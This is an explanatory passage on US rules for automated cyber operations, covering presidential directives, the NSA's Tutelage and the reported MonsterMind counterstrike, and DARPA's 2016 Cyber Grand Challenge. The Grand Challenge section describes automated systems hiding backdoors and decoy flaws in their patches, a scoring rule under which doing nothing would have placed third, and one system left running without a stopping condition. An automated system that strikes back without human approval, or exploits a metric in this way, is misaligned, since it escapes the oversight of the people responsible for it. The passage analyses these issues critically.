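The first condition might hold if the malware was about to shut down life-support machines in the hospitals, but probably not if it was copying billing records. The self-defense condition also matches one of the exceptions to foreign consent, so the United States could act against the server first and notify the neutral country later.

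The emergency power was narrower than it looks. Operations needed the President's approval mainly if they were likely to have significant consequences, and an emergency action had to be unlikely to have them, so an emergency action against a server abroad might not have needed that approval anyway. The power's clearest use was to waive a separate rule that required the President to approve operations with effects inside the United States.

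An emergency action still depended on an official judging each case. The directive came closer to pre-authorization in its plans for "persistent malicious cyber activity". Agencies were to write criteria and procedures for responding to it, and the President was to approve them. Responses had to be the minimum necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences, and agencies could use them only when network defense or law enforcement would not work in time. If the President approved such criteria, agencies might not have to seek White House approval for each intrusion. But the directive did not contain the criteria, so the leak doesn't show whether they had a trigger that software could apply.

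### The 2018 delegation

Military doctrine also divides defensive operations by where they take effect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-12*, the US military's manual for cyberspace operations, separates internal defensive measures from response actions outside the defended network. The Congressional Research Service (2023) similarly says defensive operations run inside and outside the Defense Department's network. Blocking the rented server is an internal measure, and disabling it is a response action. Doctrine defines these categories, but permission to act has to come from orders and presidential policy.

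In 2018, President Trump replaced the Obama administration's approval process with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. According to DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?* (2025), the memorandum delegated authority for timely cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense and included arrangements to keep agencies from disrupting one another's work. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former chief lawyer, wrote in 2021 that the official who receives the delegated authority, rather than the National Security Council, runs the coordination and approval process.

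Other public descriptions are brief. The Potomac Officers Club's *White House Releases Document Governing US Cyber Ops Policy* reports that the Pentagon's General Counsel spoke of a delegation of "well-defined authorities", but the definitions are classified. MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* describes the memorandum as governing approval of offensive operations. If it governs only those, it might not cover the rented server, since disabling the server to stop an attack is a defensive operation. If it does cover the server, the Secretary could approve the operation without going to the White House.

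Congress did not see the memorandum for more than a year. The Biden administration later began an interagency review, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. In April 2025 the acting head of Cyber Command still described the memorandum as the process his command used, so the delegation survived in some form.

Congress passed its own measures in 2018. Lynch (2018) explained in *Senate bill could empower America to hack back* that a Senate committee's version of the annual defense bill would have let the United States respond to an attack routed through a third country without asking that country first. His example was Russia interfering in an American election from infrastructure in Ukraine. Michael Schmitt of the Naval War College said it was the first time he had seen such a right expressly stated for cyberspace.

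Section 1642 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as adversaries. DefenseScoop describes it as essentially an authorization to use force against them in cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks". Congress also clarified that military cyber operations are a "traditional military activity", so other agencies could no longer object to an operation by arguing that it was covert action, which is subject to separate rules.

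These provisions made it easier to approve operations against known adversaries, but they do little for a defender who has found a server and does not know who rents it. To rely on section 1642, someone would have to connect the server to one of the four states and to a continuing campaign while the attack was still under way.

### The dispute over speed

At a hearing on June 12, 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military cyber operations, said that "very limiting rules of engagement" restricted how Cyber Command could respond to attacks. He asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to review the rules. In a later statement he argued that China was no longer deterred and that the United States should impose heavy consequences on it, which might mean letting Cyber Command "fight fire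 with fire". A Pentagon spokesperson had nothing to announce when asked whether a review was under way.

Bacon was partly concerned with how forcefully the United States retaliates. A response meant to deter China can come days after an attack, so his argument doesn't by itself show a need for machine-speed approval. A former military cyber official gave DefenseScoop a more direct example of delay, saying that if something happens at night or on a weekend, Cyber Command may have to either violate the framework or wait for civilian officials elsewhere in the government to return to work. If Cyber Command waited, the rented server could keep sending commands to the malware until Monday.

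Lt. Gen. William Hartman, Cyber Command's acting commander, had defended the existing process before a Senate subcommittee that April. He called it repeatable and agile and said it had increased the command's ability to carry out operations "tenfold". That may be true and still not answer the complaint about delay, because Cyber Command could carry out ten times as many planned operations while an unplanned response still had to wait for the weekend to end. Some experts told DefenseScoop that since 2018 a shortage of trained people had held back operations more than a lack of authority had.

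Hartman argued that the process was fast enough, while others defended its checks. After reading the 2018 memorandum, Representative Jim Langevin said he was "now more confident that the necessary checks are in place" to keep US operations from undermining the stability of cyberspace, MeriTalk reported. The White House's 2012 directive gave more specific reasons for review. Officials had to consider what intelligence an operation might gain or lose, whether the target might retaliate, how other countries would react and whether the operation would encourage unwelcome behavior by other states.

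I find the point about intelligence the most persuasive of these.

A US intelligence agency might already be watching the rented server to identify the renter, and disabling the server would end that surveillance. Cyber Command might not know about the surveillance unless it asked.

Critics of interagency review worry that other agencies will use it to block operations. In 2022 Representative Mike Gallagher urged President Biden to preserve the 2018 delegation and objected to adding interagency oversight (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*). Corn argued that a process is badly designed if it lets participants take over a decision without being accountable for it. He accepted that decision-makers need good information, but wanted the process to fit the time available and to combine central intent with decentralized action.

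Tom Wingfield, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon cyber official, told DefenseScoop that AI might help keep senior officials informed, and that building in limits could replace "clunky 20th century techniques for reporting and waiting for permission". He thought operations would need less oversight as forces got better at identifying targets, reaching them and confining the effects to them. Two of these are hard with the rented server, because the defenders don't know who is using it and disabling it would also cut off the other customers.

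### The August 2026 memorandum

On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gives private firms a role in operations against foreign criminal groups but no standing authority to act. The memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), directs the National Coordination Center, a federal body, to create a program for vetted US companies. The operations may involve secretly entering systems to collect information, or manipulating, disrupting or destroying systems and data.

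Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, run the program. They must "review every cyber operations package and provide written approval and direction" before a company may act. They may not approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

That limit is narrower than the "significant consequences" in Obama's Directive 20, which required the President's approval for operations likely to seriously harm foreign policy. The 2026 memorandum has no equivalent rule, though the program's procedures must provide for coordination with other departments, including the State Department.

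Under this program, the hospitals could give the server's address to a participating company, which could propose an operation to disable it. The company would have to wait for the directors' written approval, even if the malware was spreading quickly. It could still take any defensive measure that was already lawful, such as helping the hospitals block the server.

If an American company controlled the server, the operation might need further authorization, possibly from a court, even though the server was abroad. If the participating company learned of that control only after starting the operation, it would have to stop, limit the consequences under the program's procedures and immediately notify the center.

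Uncertainty about the renter would be less of an obstacle than under section 1642. The program covers foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans and are not part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. Officials are to assume that a foreign group has no such connection "unless clear intelligence exists" to establish one. They would still need grounds to believe that a foreign criminal group was using the server. But when the evidence of state involvement is unclear, the presumption favors going ahead, and the program could act against a foreign government's operation by mistake.

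The memorandum requires the program to comply with US international obligations but doesn't repeat Directive 20's rule on foreign consent. It leaves much of the workflow to a classified annex and to operating procedures due by October 11, 2026.

It is also unclear who would carry out the operations. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the directors may approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that federal employees might conduct them while companies propose targets and supply tools. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a fact sheet, likewise emphasizes federal law enforcement. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) instead interprets the memorandum as authorizing companies to combat criminal groups directly. The memorandum's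 definition of participating companies supports that interpretation, because it says they "will be authorized to conduct cyber operations" under government direction.

Lawyers at Wiley (Mondaq, 2026) conclude that the memorandum does not authorize hack back, since companies may act only with the government's express approval and under its supervision. The memorandum is stricter about approval than the Graves bills, under which a victim would have needed the FBI only to acknowledge a notice. But it allows more than the bills did, because an approved operation may destroy data or disable systems.

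Companies may not want to take part. The agencies may require each one to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at companies large enough to make a difference will accept the poorly defined legal and operational risks.

### Whether a machine may decide

None of these public texts authorizes a machine to decide to act against someone else's computer. The Standing Rules leave the judgment to commanders, and the guidance on tailoring the rules to a mission includes the caution that rules of engagement "can never substitute for their sound judgment". Directive 20 assigned decisions on emergency action to the head of an agency. The 2026 memorandum requires written approval from the program's directors.

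The memorandum directs the National Coordination Center to use automation to "streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", as long as this meets the memorandum's other requirements. Software could therefore assemble a proposal or check it for conflicts with other operations, but the directors would still have to approve it.

It is less clear how much a single approval could cover, because the White House does not define a "cyber operations package". If the directors approved a package covering every server that sends orders to a particular strain of malware, software might find and disable servers that no official had examined. The procedures must include standard templates for identifying targets, which suggests that officials expect to review specific targets, but the memorandum does not expressly rule out a broader package.

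Directive 20's approval process did not cover network defense, so an owner could let software inside the defended network block the rented server automatically without asking the President or a foreign government.

The classified material might contain broader permissions. Sources told DefenseScoop that presidential policies had, over time, limited pre-authorization for offensive measures to "certain defined circumstances". This implies some pre-authorization remains, but not that a machine may decide when to use it. Any US program that struck back abroad without human approval, as the NSA's MonsterMind reportedly would have, would need permission not found in these public texts.

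## The NSA's Tutelage and the reported MonsterMind program

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence for the United States and defends some of the government's most sensitive networks. By early 2011 it was running an automatic defense called Tutelage at the edge of US military networks. NSA slides describe Tutelage in some detail. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's documents, told *Wired* that the NSA was also working on MonsterMind, a program that would counterattack with no human involved. Snowden is the only source for the claim that MonsterMind would counterattack, and no published document confirms it.

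### Preparing a response before the attack

The main source on Tutelage is the NSA's *TUTELAGE* (2015), a 30-slide deck that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published in January 2015. The deck is undated, but its latest figures come from February and March 2011. The NSA's threat operations center produced it, according to a short description by the American Civil Liberties Union, *Tutelage* (2016).

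Before Tutelage, analysts worked through logs by hand after an intrusion and then notified the victim. With Tutelage, the NSA did much of that work before the attack. It spied on foreign hackers to learn what tools they were building, wrote a response to a particular tool, and installed that response where military networks meet the internet. Sensors there monitored traffic for the tool.

In one case from the slides, the NSA prepared a response in 2009 to an attack by a group it called Byzantine Hades. The attack came in October 2010, when the group sent a disguised malicious PDF to four people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Chief of Naval Operations. The response stopped the attack. The NSA had therefore had at least nine months to study what it would be responding to, far longer than a defender has when software reacts to something merely suspicious. The NSA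 would not have had a tailored response for an attacker whose tools it had not discovered.

By February 11, 2011, Tutelage had 794 "operational effects" in place against 28 categories of threat. The categories ranged from ordinary criminal malware, such as Zeus, to Bishop Knight, which the glossary *NSA's TAO Division Codewords* identifies as Chinese attacks on NASA and the Defense and Energy departments. The deck presents only successes, with no count of attacks that got through or of legitimate traffic that Tutelage disrupted.

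### What Tutelage did to traffic

Tutelage worked "in line", meaning that traffic passed through it on the way in or out, so it could change the traffic as well as watch it. The slides define six responses:

| Response | What Tutelage did | Where it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reported malicious activity to other parts of Tutelage or to NSA intelligence units | Inside the NSA, though a unit that received the report might act elsewhere |
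| Block | Refused traffic to or from particular addresses and ports | At the military network's boundary |
| Latency | Secretly slowed an attacker's traffic to give other responses more time | At the boundary |
| Redirect | Sent the activity to a different destination, such as a safe server | At the boundary, if the defender controlled the new destination |
| Intercept | Let an attack appear to succeed although it never reached its target | At the boundary, but the attacker saw a false result |
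| Substitute | Replaced content in either direction; in the slide's illustration, "attack" becomes "sleep" | At the boundary, but altered outgoing content reached an outside machine |

Blocking and slowing traffic are internal defensive measures. Redirecting, intercepting and substituting are forms of deception, and they are also internal in Denning and Strawser's terms as long as the false content carries no code onto the attacker's machine. None of the six definitions describes breaking into anyone's computer. An NSA diagram that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2014 similarly places the "active response" (block, reroute, alter) between the internet and the protected network.

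The Pentagon had already described such systems in public. *Lynn: Cyberspace is the New Domain of Warfare*, a Pentagon article, quotes Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn on NSA-pioneered systems that automatically counter intrusions in real time and are "part sensor, part sentry, part sharpshooter". He did not name Tutelage. The responses in the table are closer to guarding a network than to the return fire that "sharpshooter" might suggest.

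### Which blocks needed approval

Some of Tutelage's blocks were fully automatic. The activist movement Anonymous and others used a free program, the Low Orbit Ion Cannon, to flood websites with traffic. The NSA wrote signatures to detect text that the program put in its packets, including "Sweet_dreams_from_AnonOPs". Once an address had sent more than a set number of matching packets, Tutelage blocked it from communicating with any Defense Department machine.

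This rule has a clear trigger, permits a single action and takes effect inside the department's own networks. The slides don't name the official who approved it or specify when a block would end.

Other blocks needed a person's approval. On December 23 of an unspecified year, analysts found a phishing campaign with the subject line "Merry Christmas" and identified two internet domains that its malware contacted. Within three hours they had obtained Cyber Command's approval and stopped military computers from reaching the domains. A week later they found another domain, and within 20 minutes they had obtained approval and blocked it.

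The slides don't include a reason why these blocks needed approval when the flood rule did not. A plausible one is that the analysts had just discovered the domains, so nobody could have approved blocking them in advance. Twenty minutes is quick for a human decision, but NotPetya took only seven minutes to finish spreading through Maersk.

### Passing targets to offensive systems

Tutelage's alerts might have led to action beyond the boundary. Two slides on future capabilities state that "TUTELAGE can tip QUANTUM to enable offensive action in adversary space." Quantum was a family of NSA techniques for injecting traffic into other people's internet connections. With such a link, detecting an attack on a military network could lead to an operation against a foreign computer, which would be an external response action.

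Neither slide mentions human approval. That leaves three possibilities: someone would have approved each operation, someone would have approved a list of targets beforehand, or the software would have acted against any source it detected. Only the last would resemble what Snowden described.

The NSA's emphasis on speed makes it unlikely that a person approved each injection. According to NSA slides on QFIRE, a system then under development for "forward-based defense", Quantum's success depended largely on the delay between a tip and the action. QFIRE would have shortened that delay by sensing, deciding and injecting traffic in the same place. According to another Tutelage slide, real-time codebreaking would let Quantum operations happen "at net-speed". A person could not approve individual packets at that speed, but could have chosen the target days earlier, as Georgian officials did before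 their spyware ran by itself.

"Offensive action" might also have meant spying rather than damage. Other NSA slides describe breaking into foreign hackers' operations to steal their "tools, tradecraft, targets and take". The slides call the use of Tutelage for this kind of break-in "integrated cyber operations".

One of the two slides on tipping Quantum is headed "Quantum Shooter". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists a separate document, *NSA Document on QUANTUMSHOOTER* (2015), which describes an implant for remotely controlling computers "from unknown third parties". If the description is accurate, some of the computers may have belonged to bystanders.

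These documents make an automatic counterstrike look technically plausible. They do not mention MonsterMind, and they don't establish that the NSA built one.

### What Snowden told *Wired*

The journalist James Bamford interviewed Snowden in Moscow and published the account in *Wired* on August 13, 2014. Schneier (2014), in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, quotes its main passage on MonsterMind. The software would constantly look for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks and automatically block an attack from entering the country. Bamford wrote that similar programs had existed for decades, but that MonsterMind was new in that it would "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

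The passage is Bamford's description, not a quotation from a document or a specification. It leaves out what "fire back" meant in practice, which matters because flooding a server, crashing it and secretly copying its files would carry very different risks.

Press accounts also differed on whether the program existed yet. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports that the interview described MonsterMind as "in the works", and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA’s ‘MonsterMind’ Defense System Could Launch Cyber Counterattacks Against Hackers* calls it a system under development. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* instead reports that the agency "has developed" the software. All three relied on the same interview, so the more cautious wording is safer.

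The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the account. Its spokeswoman, Vanee Vines, said that if Snowden wanted to discuss his activities, he should do so with the Justice Department and return to face the charges against him.

### The Russian hospital

Snowden's best-known objection was that attacks "can be spoofed". Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

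The attacker could do this by forging the source address on the packets. That works for a flood of one-way traffic but is much less useful for a break-in, because the victim's replies go to the forged address and the attacker never sees them. For a break-in, the attacker would more likely take over a computer at the hospital and work through it.

Suppose the attacker in China does that, and MonsterMind detects the attack on an American network. It blocks the traffic and then disables the hospital computer. MonsterMind correctly identified the machine sending the hostile packets, but the hospital has lost a computer it may need for patients, and the attacker can move to another compromised machine. Russian officials, who may not know about the Chinese intruder, see an American attack on a hospital. They might retaliate, and if Russia had its own automatic system, that system might strike back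 before either government understood the mistake. An attacker could also provoke such a confrontation on purpose.

Better tracing would help, but it takes time. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) recommends combining covert, passive attribution with delayed or conditional active responses. In the hospital example, that might mean blocking the attack at once but not striking back at the computer until investigators had traced the intruder. The delay would remove the main reason for automating the counterstrike.

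In the same *Wired* interview, Snowden said an intelligence officer had told him that NSA hackers tried to break into a core router at a major Syrian internet provider in 2012, accidentally disabled it and cut Syria off from the internet. The story is secondhand, and commenters on Schneier's blog doubted that one router could have had that effect. If it is true, a human team that had chosen its target and prepared the operation still caused an outage it did not intend. Software attacking a machine it had only just detected would have less information about the consequences.

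### Inspecting everyone's traffic

Snowden also objected on privacy grounds. He argued that the NSA would have to examine all traffic entering the country to find attacks. He said this would violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures, by "seizing private communications without a warrant" or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

Tutelage raised this problem on a smaller scale because it inspected only traffic to and from the Defense Department's own networks. A national system would inspect messages between private people who had no dealings with the military.

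How intrusive that would be depends on what the software reads. It can check addresses and ports using only the information needed to deliver a packet, but it has to read the packet's contents to match a phrase such as "Sweet_dreams_from_AnonOPs". Infosecurity Magazine described MonsterMind as scanning metadata, which is information about communications rather than their contents. A system limited to metadata would miss attacks that can be recognized only from the contents of packets.

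Snowden treated the inspection itself as unconstitutional. A defender of the program could reply that if software scans a message and immediately discards it, nothing has been seized in the ordinary sense. The government would still have equipment that could keep the messages, though, and a change in its rules might be enough to turn a defensive filter into a surveillance system. The NSA was already collecting some related data under Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. An NSA slide published in June 2015 lists "cyber signatures and I.P. addresses" in its description of that collection.

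Fixing the spoofing problem would make the privacy problem worse. To learn that the attack on the hospital began in China, the NSA would need records of connections the attacker made before reaching the United States. The Christian Science Monitor cites a House technology subcommittee that considered this kind of tracing in 2010 and concluded that following every interaction was "impractical and quite likely unconstitutional".

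Snowden wanted encryption to become universal so that mass surveillance would end. But encryption would also limit defense, because software at the border could not search an attacker's encrypted traffic for a telltale phrase unless the NSA could break the encryption quickly enough.

### Whether blocking would be enough

Sean Sullivan, a security consultant at F-Secure, told Infosecurity Magazine that MonsterMind might end up attacking hijacked computers belonging to Americans or citizens of allied countries. He also thought a counterattack was useful only against an adversary with something to lose. North Korea had so little connected to the internet that, even if it attacked from its own servers, there would be nothing else to hit.

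This argument is strong against return fire as punishment or deterrence but weaker against return fire as a way to stop an attack, because disabling a server can interrupt the attack even if its owner has nothing else to lose. Sullivan proposed spending a fraction of the money on finding and fixing vulnerabilities instead. He gave no figures, but repairs would work regardless of who the attacker was.

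Heather Roff, a scholar who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, argued for separating the two halves of the program in *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine* (Duck of Minerva, 2014). She called automatic blocking "morally and legally unproblematic" but objected to the automatic counterstrike. She argued that a programmer who writes a counterstrike in advance cannot know how much force a future attack will justify or which civilian systems the strike will affect. Under US targeting doctrine, a commander should choose a target and a military lawyer should review it, but an automatic strike skips both steps. Directive 20, in force at the time, also assigned such decisions to senior officials.

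Roff wrote as though the NSA was already using MonsterMind, and she assumed that it might apply a single standard response to every attack, but neither had been established. Her most useful point, which doesn't depend on either, is that there seems to be no good reason to strike back without human oversight if the software can already stop the attack at the border.

Blocking an attack at the American border would protect American networks, but a server left running could continue to attack other countries or try a new route into the United States. This is one possible reason to disable the server as well. Once the block is in place, however, the defender has at least some time to ask who owns the server and whether disabling it is worth the risk.

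Roff was too quick to call the blocking unproblematic. A mistaken block damages nothing on the other end, such as the Russian hospital, but blocking still raises the Fourth Amendment question, because a national system has to inspect the same traffic whether it blocks an attack or answers it. An attacker who forges addresses might also trick a defender into blocking services the defender needs.

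## DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom on August 4, 2016, two years after Snowden described MonsterMind. Seven computers attacked one another's software for more than eight hours without human direction. DARPA released the contest data, and the organizers and several teams have explained how the machines worked.

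DARPA wanted to speed up patching, and its contest gave machines minutes to find and fix flaws. According to DARPA (2016), the Heartbleed flaw had existed in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it and circulated a fix. Analysts estimated that such flaws lasted ten months on average.

### Seven machines on a closed network

More than 100 teams registered, and a qualifying event in June 2015 reduced them to seven. Each finalist built a "cyber reasoning system", which finds flaws in programs, repairs them and writes attacks that exploit them. Three of these systems matter most here. ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, built Mayhem. TECHx, a team from the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, built Xandra. Shellphish, a group of hackers based at the University of California,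 Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish.

David Brumley, ForAllSecure's chief executive, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them* that the teams set up their machines the night before the contest, and DARPA then cut off all access. The network had no connection to the outside world. During the contest, Brumley and his colleagues could see little more than their machine's temperature and power consumption.

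The programs under attack ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA created for the contest. Programs use system calls to have an operating system do basic jobs, such as sending data or opening a file. DECREE had only seven system calls, compared with hundreds in Linux, and it could not store files. This made its programs far easier to analyze than ordinary software. DECREE also limited the risk because, as GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* points out, a system built for it would have been useless if it had escaped.

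### One round, step by step

The final had 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. At the start of each round, DARPA's server listed the services in play, usually 15. Each service was a small network program in which its author had planted at least one flaw, and every contestant began with an identical copy. DARPA supplied the binary, the machine code that a processor runs, but not the human-readable source code. It also supplied recordings of network traffic, in which rivals' attacks were mixed with normal use.

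The system then searched the program for a flaw. Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish all combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution treats the program's logic as equations and solves them. If a program crashes when x + 5 = 7, a fuzzer tries numbers until it reaches 2, while symbolic execution works out the answer. Fuzzing is fast but gets stuck at difficult checks, such as a password, which symbolic execution can pass, though it is slow on large programs. In the final, Mayhem found 67 percent of its bugs by fuzzing and 33 by symbolic execution, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018). The fuzzer often succeeded only because symbolic execution had first reached a promising part of the program.

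Next, Mayhem prepared several patches for each program. Some added general protections that did not depend on any known flaw, and others inserted a check where Mayhem had caused a crash. Mayhem then replayed test inputs to see whether the patched program still worked and how much slower it ran.

The system also tried to build a proof of vulnerability, a working attack on the service. DARPA accepted two kinds. The first crashed the program with previously agreed values in two parts of the processor, which stood in for an intruder running code on the machine. The second read four bytes from a secret page of memory, which stood in for stealing data.

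Finally, the system chose what to submit: a patch, an attack aimed at a particular rival, a filter for incoming traffic, or nothing. No system could launch an attack or install a patch directly. Team Shellphish's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) explains that everything went through DARPA's server, so that DARPA controlled when and how often attacks ran. An attack went live one round after submission and a patch two rounds after, with the service down during the round in between. Rivals could use that time to download the patched program and look for remaining flaws.

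### When a patch costs more than it saves

Two of DARPA's formulas appeared on screen during the event and contradicted each other. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, later set out the formula that they and the other organizers had used. For each service in each round, a system's score was the product of three terms, which the published results multiply by 100:

Points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

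- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two marks, one for how much of the program still worked and one for performance. The performance mark depended on the largest of four increases: memory use, processor time, response time and a quarter of the growth in file size. An increase of up to 5 percent carried no penalty.
- **Security** was 2 if no rival successfully attacked the service in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
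- **Evaluation** was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies of the service the system successfully attacked.

If a system's service worked perfectly, nobody exploited it, and the system's own attack succeeded against two of its six rivals, the system would score 100 × 1 × 2 × (1 + 2/6), or about 267 points out of a maximum of 400. In the round when a patch took the service down, availability was 0, which made the whole score 0.

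Suppose a service has ten rounds left and the system has no attack of its own, so evaluation stays at 1. Each round is worth 200 points if nobody exploits the service and 100 if somebody does. Installing a patch forfeits one round's points, then protects the service completely. The table compares three options: leaving the service alone, installing a patch that causes no slowdown, and installing one that reduces availability to 0.9.

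| Rounds in which a rival would exploit the unpatched service | No patch | Patch, availability 1 | Patch, availability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,620 |

Even a perfect patch must prevent two rounds of successful attacks to make up for the points lost by installing it, and the slower patch must prevent four. A system that patches an unthreatened service loses 200 points or more with no benefit.

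The right choice therefore depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a rival that finds the flaw would exploit it in five of the ten rounds. A perfect patch then gains 300 points if the attack comes and loses 200 if it doesn't. Patching everything gains an average of 150 points per service if rivals exploit 70 percent of services, but loses almost 80 if they exploit 24 percent.

The Shellphish team assumed that rivals would exploit about 70 percent of the services, based on how many had crashed in the qualifying event. In the final, rivals exploited only 20 of 82, or about 24 percent.

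### How Mayhem won while it was broken

Mayhem won the $2 million first prize, Xandra won $1 million and Mechanical Phish $750,000. The last two columns of the table, from Shellphish's analysis, give the number of services each system exploited and the number on which rivals exploited it.

| System | Team | Points | Services it exploited | Services on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
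| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Several hours into the contest, Mayhem stopped submitting anything. Its team asked for a reboot, and the organizers refused. Accounts differ on when Mayhem stopped. Brumley puts it after round 40, while Shellphish dates Mayhem's last successful attack to round 49. *The Only Winning Move* (2016), an independent analysis of DARPA's data, reports that Mayhem was idle for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data.

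Mayhem could win anyway because, according to the round-by-round scores in that analysis, it was about 9,000 points ahead of Xandra by the end of round 40. Xandra closed the gap by only about 1,000 points in the remaining 55 rounds. Mayhem lost little ground while idle because its services kept running and earned 200 points in each round in which nobody exploited them.

*The Only Winning Move* estimates that a system that did nothing from start to finish would have scored 258,500 points and come third. Shellphish's estimate of 255,678 would also have placed third. Both calculations assume that an attack that worked against at least one contestant would have worked against the idle system, and neither can account for attacks that failed only because every real rival had already patched. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) treats the result as a warning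 that reducing security to a single number can reward bad security.

An idle system could not do well in the qualifying event, because the organizers tested every program against attacks written by the people who had planted the flaws, and a system that returned the original program scored zero. In the final, the organizers relied on the contestants to attack one another, and the contestants found few of the flaws. An idle system did well there mainly because its opponents were weak, and real defenders can't count on weak attackers.

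The systems did better on some famous flaws that DARPA recreated for the contest. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reports that six of the seven patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that took out 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003. Six also patched Heartbleed, although only one could demonstrate an attack on it.

### Three rules for deciding when to patch

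Mayhem's designers had expected patches to have serious drawbacks, and they built an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, to decide when to install one. If a patch slowed a service by more than about 5 percent, Mayhem might keep the flawed original program unless it had evidence of an attack. By Shellphish's count, Mayhem patched only ten services in the whole contest.

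Mechanical Phish followed a much simpler rule for patching. In a service's second round, it installed its best patch unless it had an attack ready. In that case, it waited one round so that the attack could run against unpatched rivals. If the patched service then performed too poorly, Mechanical Phish restored the original and never patched that service again.

This rule left Mechanical Phish with the fewest compromised services of any system but kept the team from placing higher. Shellphish estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime after patches. It also estimated that the same system would have come second with 267,065 points if it had never patched, and won with 271,506 if it had patched each service only after launching its own attack. The rationale for patching then was that rivals could copy the attack from the recorded traffic and might soon use it themselves.

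Xandra's patching rule is harder to establish. Shellphish inferred that Xandra probably patched only after detecting an attack, because rivals had exploited it on more services than they did Mechanical Phish, but fewer times in total. Nguyen-Tuong (2018) reports in *Xandra* that the system came first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation. It placed second overall with an average offense because its defense was good and added little overhead.

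Price and colleagues thought the best strategy would have been to patch in response to a successful attack, because rivals exploited so few services. Shellphish agreed in principle but had found it very hard to tell when an attack had succeeded. A service might crash for other reasons, and replaying the traffic did not always reproduce what had happened. This is harder for real defenders, because the contest's systems received nearly all the traffic and everyone else on the network was known to be either hostile or DARPA.

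### Rules that misfired

Some systems did worse because they followed their rules. In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched one service, and the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. Following its rule, Mechanical Phish withdrew every patch, which took the services down for a round and left them unprotected afterwards. Its score fell from 2,792 points in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40. The performance drop occurred because measurements of one service were affecting those of others, not because the other patches had become faulty. Two other teams told Shellphish that they had the same problem.

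Shellphish's tests before the final gave little indication of how often its patches would cause problems. The patches broke or badly slowed fewer than 2 percent of the programs from the qualifying event, but in the final, the team's system, Mechanical Phish, had to withdraw 17 of 78 patches.

The organizers describe another, unnamed team whose system sensibly waited for signs of an attack before patching a service, but left the service broken if the patch broke it. At the last minute, the team had removed the code that responded to poor availability. The system was in effect authorized to act without a stopping condition, and nobody could reach the machine to restore the code.

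Other surprises came from opponents. One team put a decoy flaw in most of its patched programs. The flaw looked exploitable in rivals' analysis tools, but no attack could reach it on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Multiple teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied one, but no rival did. An automatic defense that uses patches from unknown sources would need some way to detect such back doors.

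### Mayhem against human teams

DEF CON, the hacking conference held alongside the contest, invited Mayhem to play in its annual capture-the-flag tournament, which began the next day. DARPA's program manager, Mike Walker, who had once competed in the tournament, said that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The winning team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, scored 113,555, and the team just above Mayhem scored 73,368. Brumley, who was also the winners' faculty mentor, reports that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

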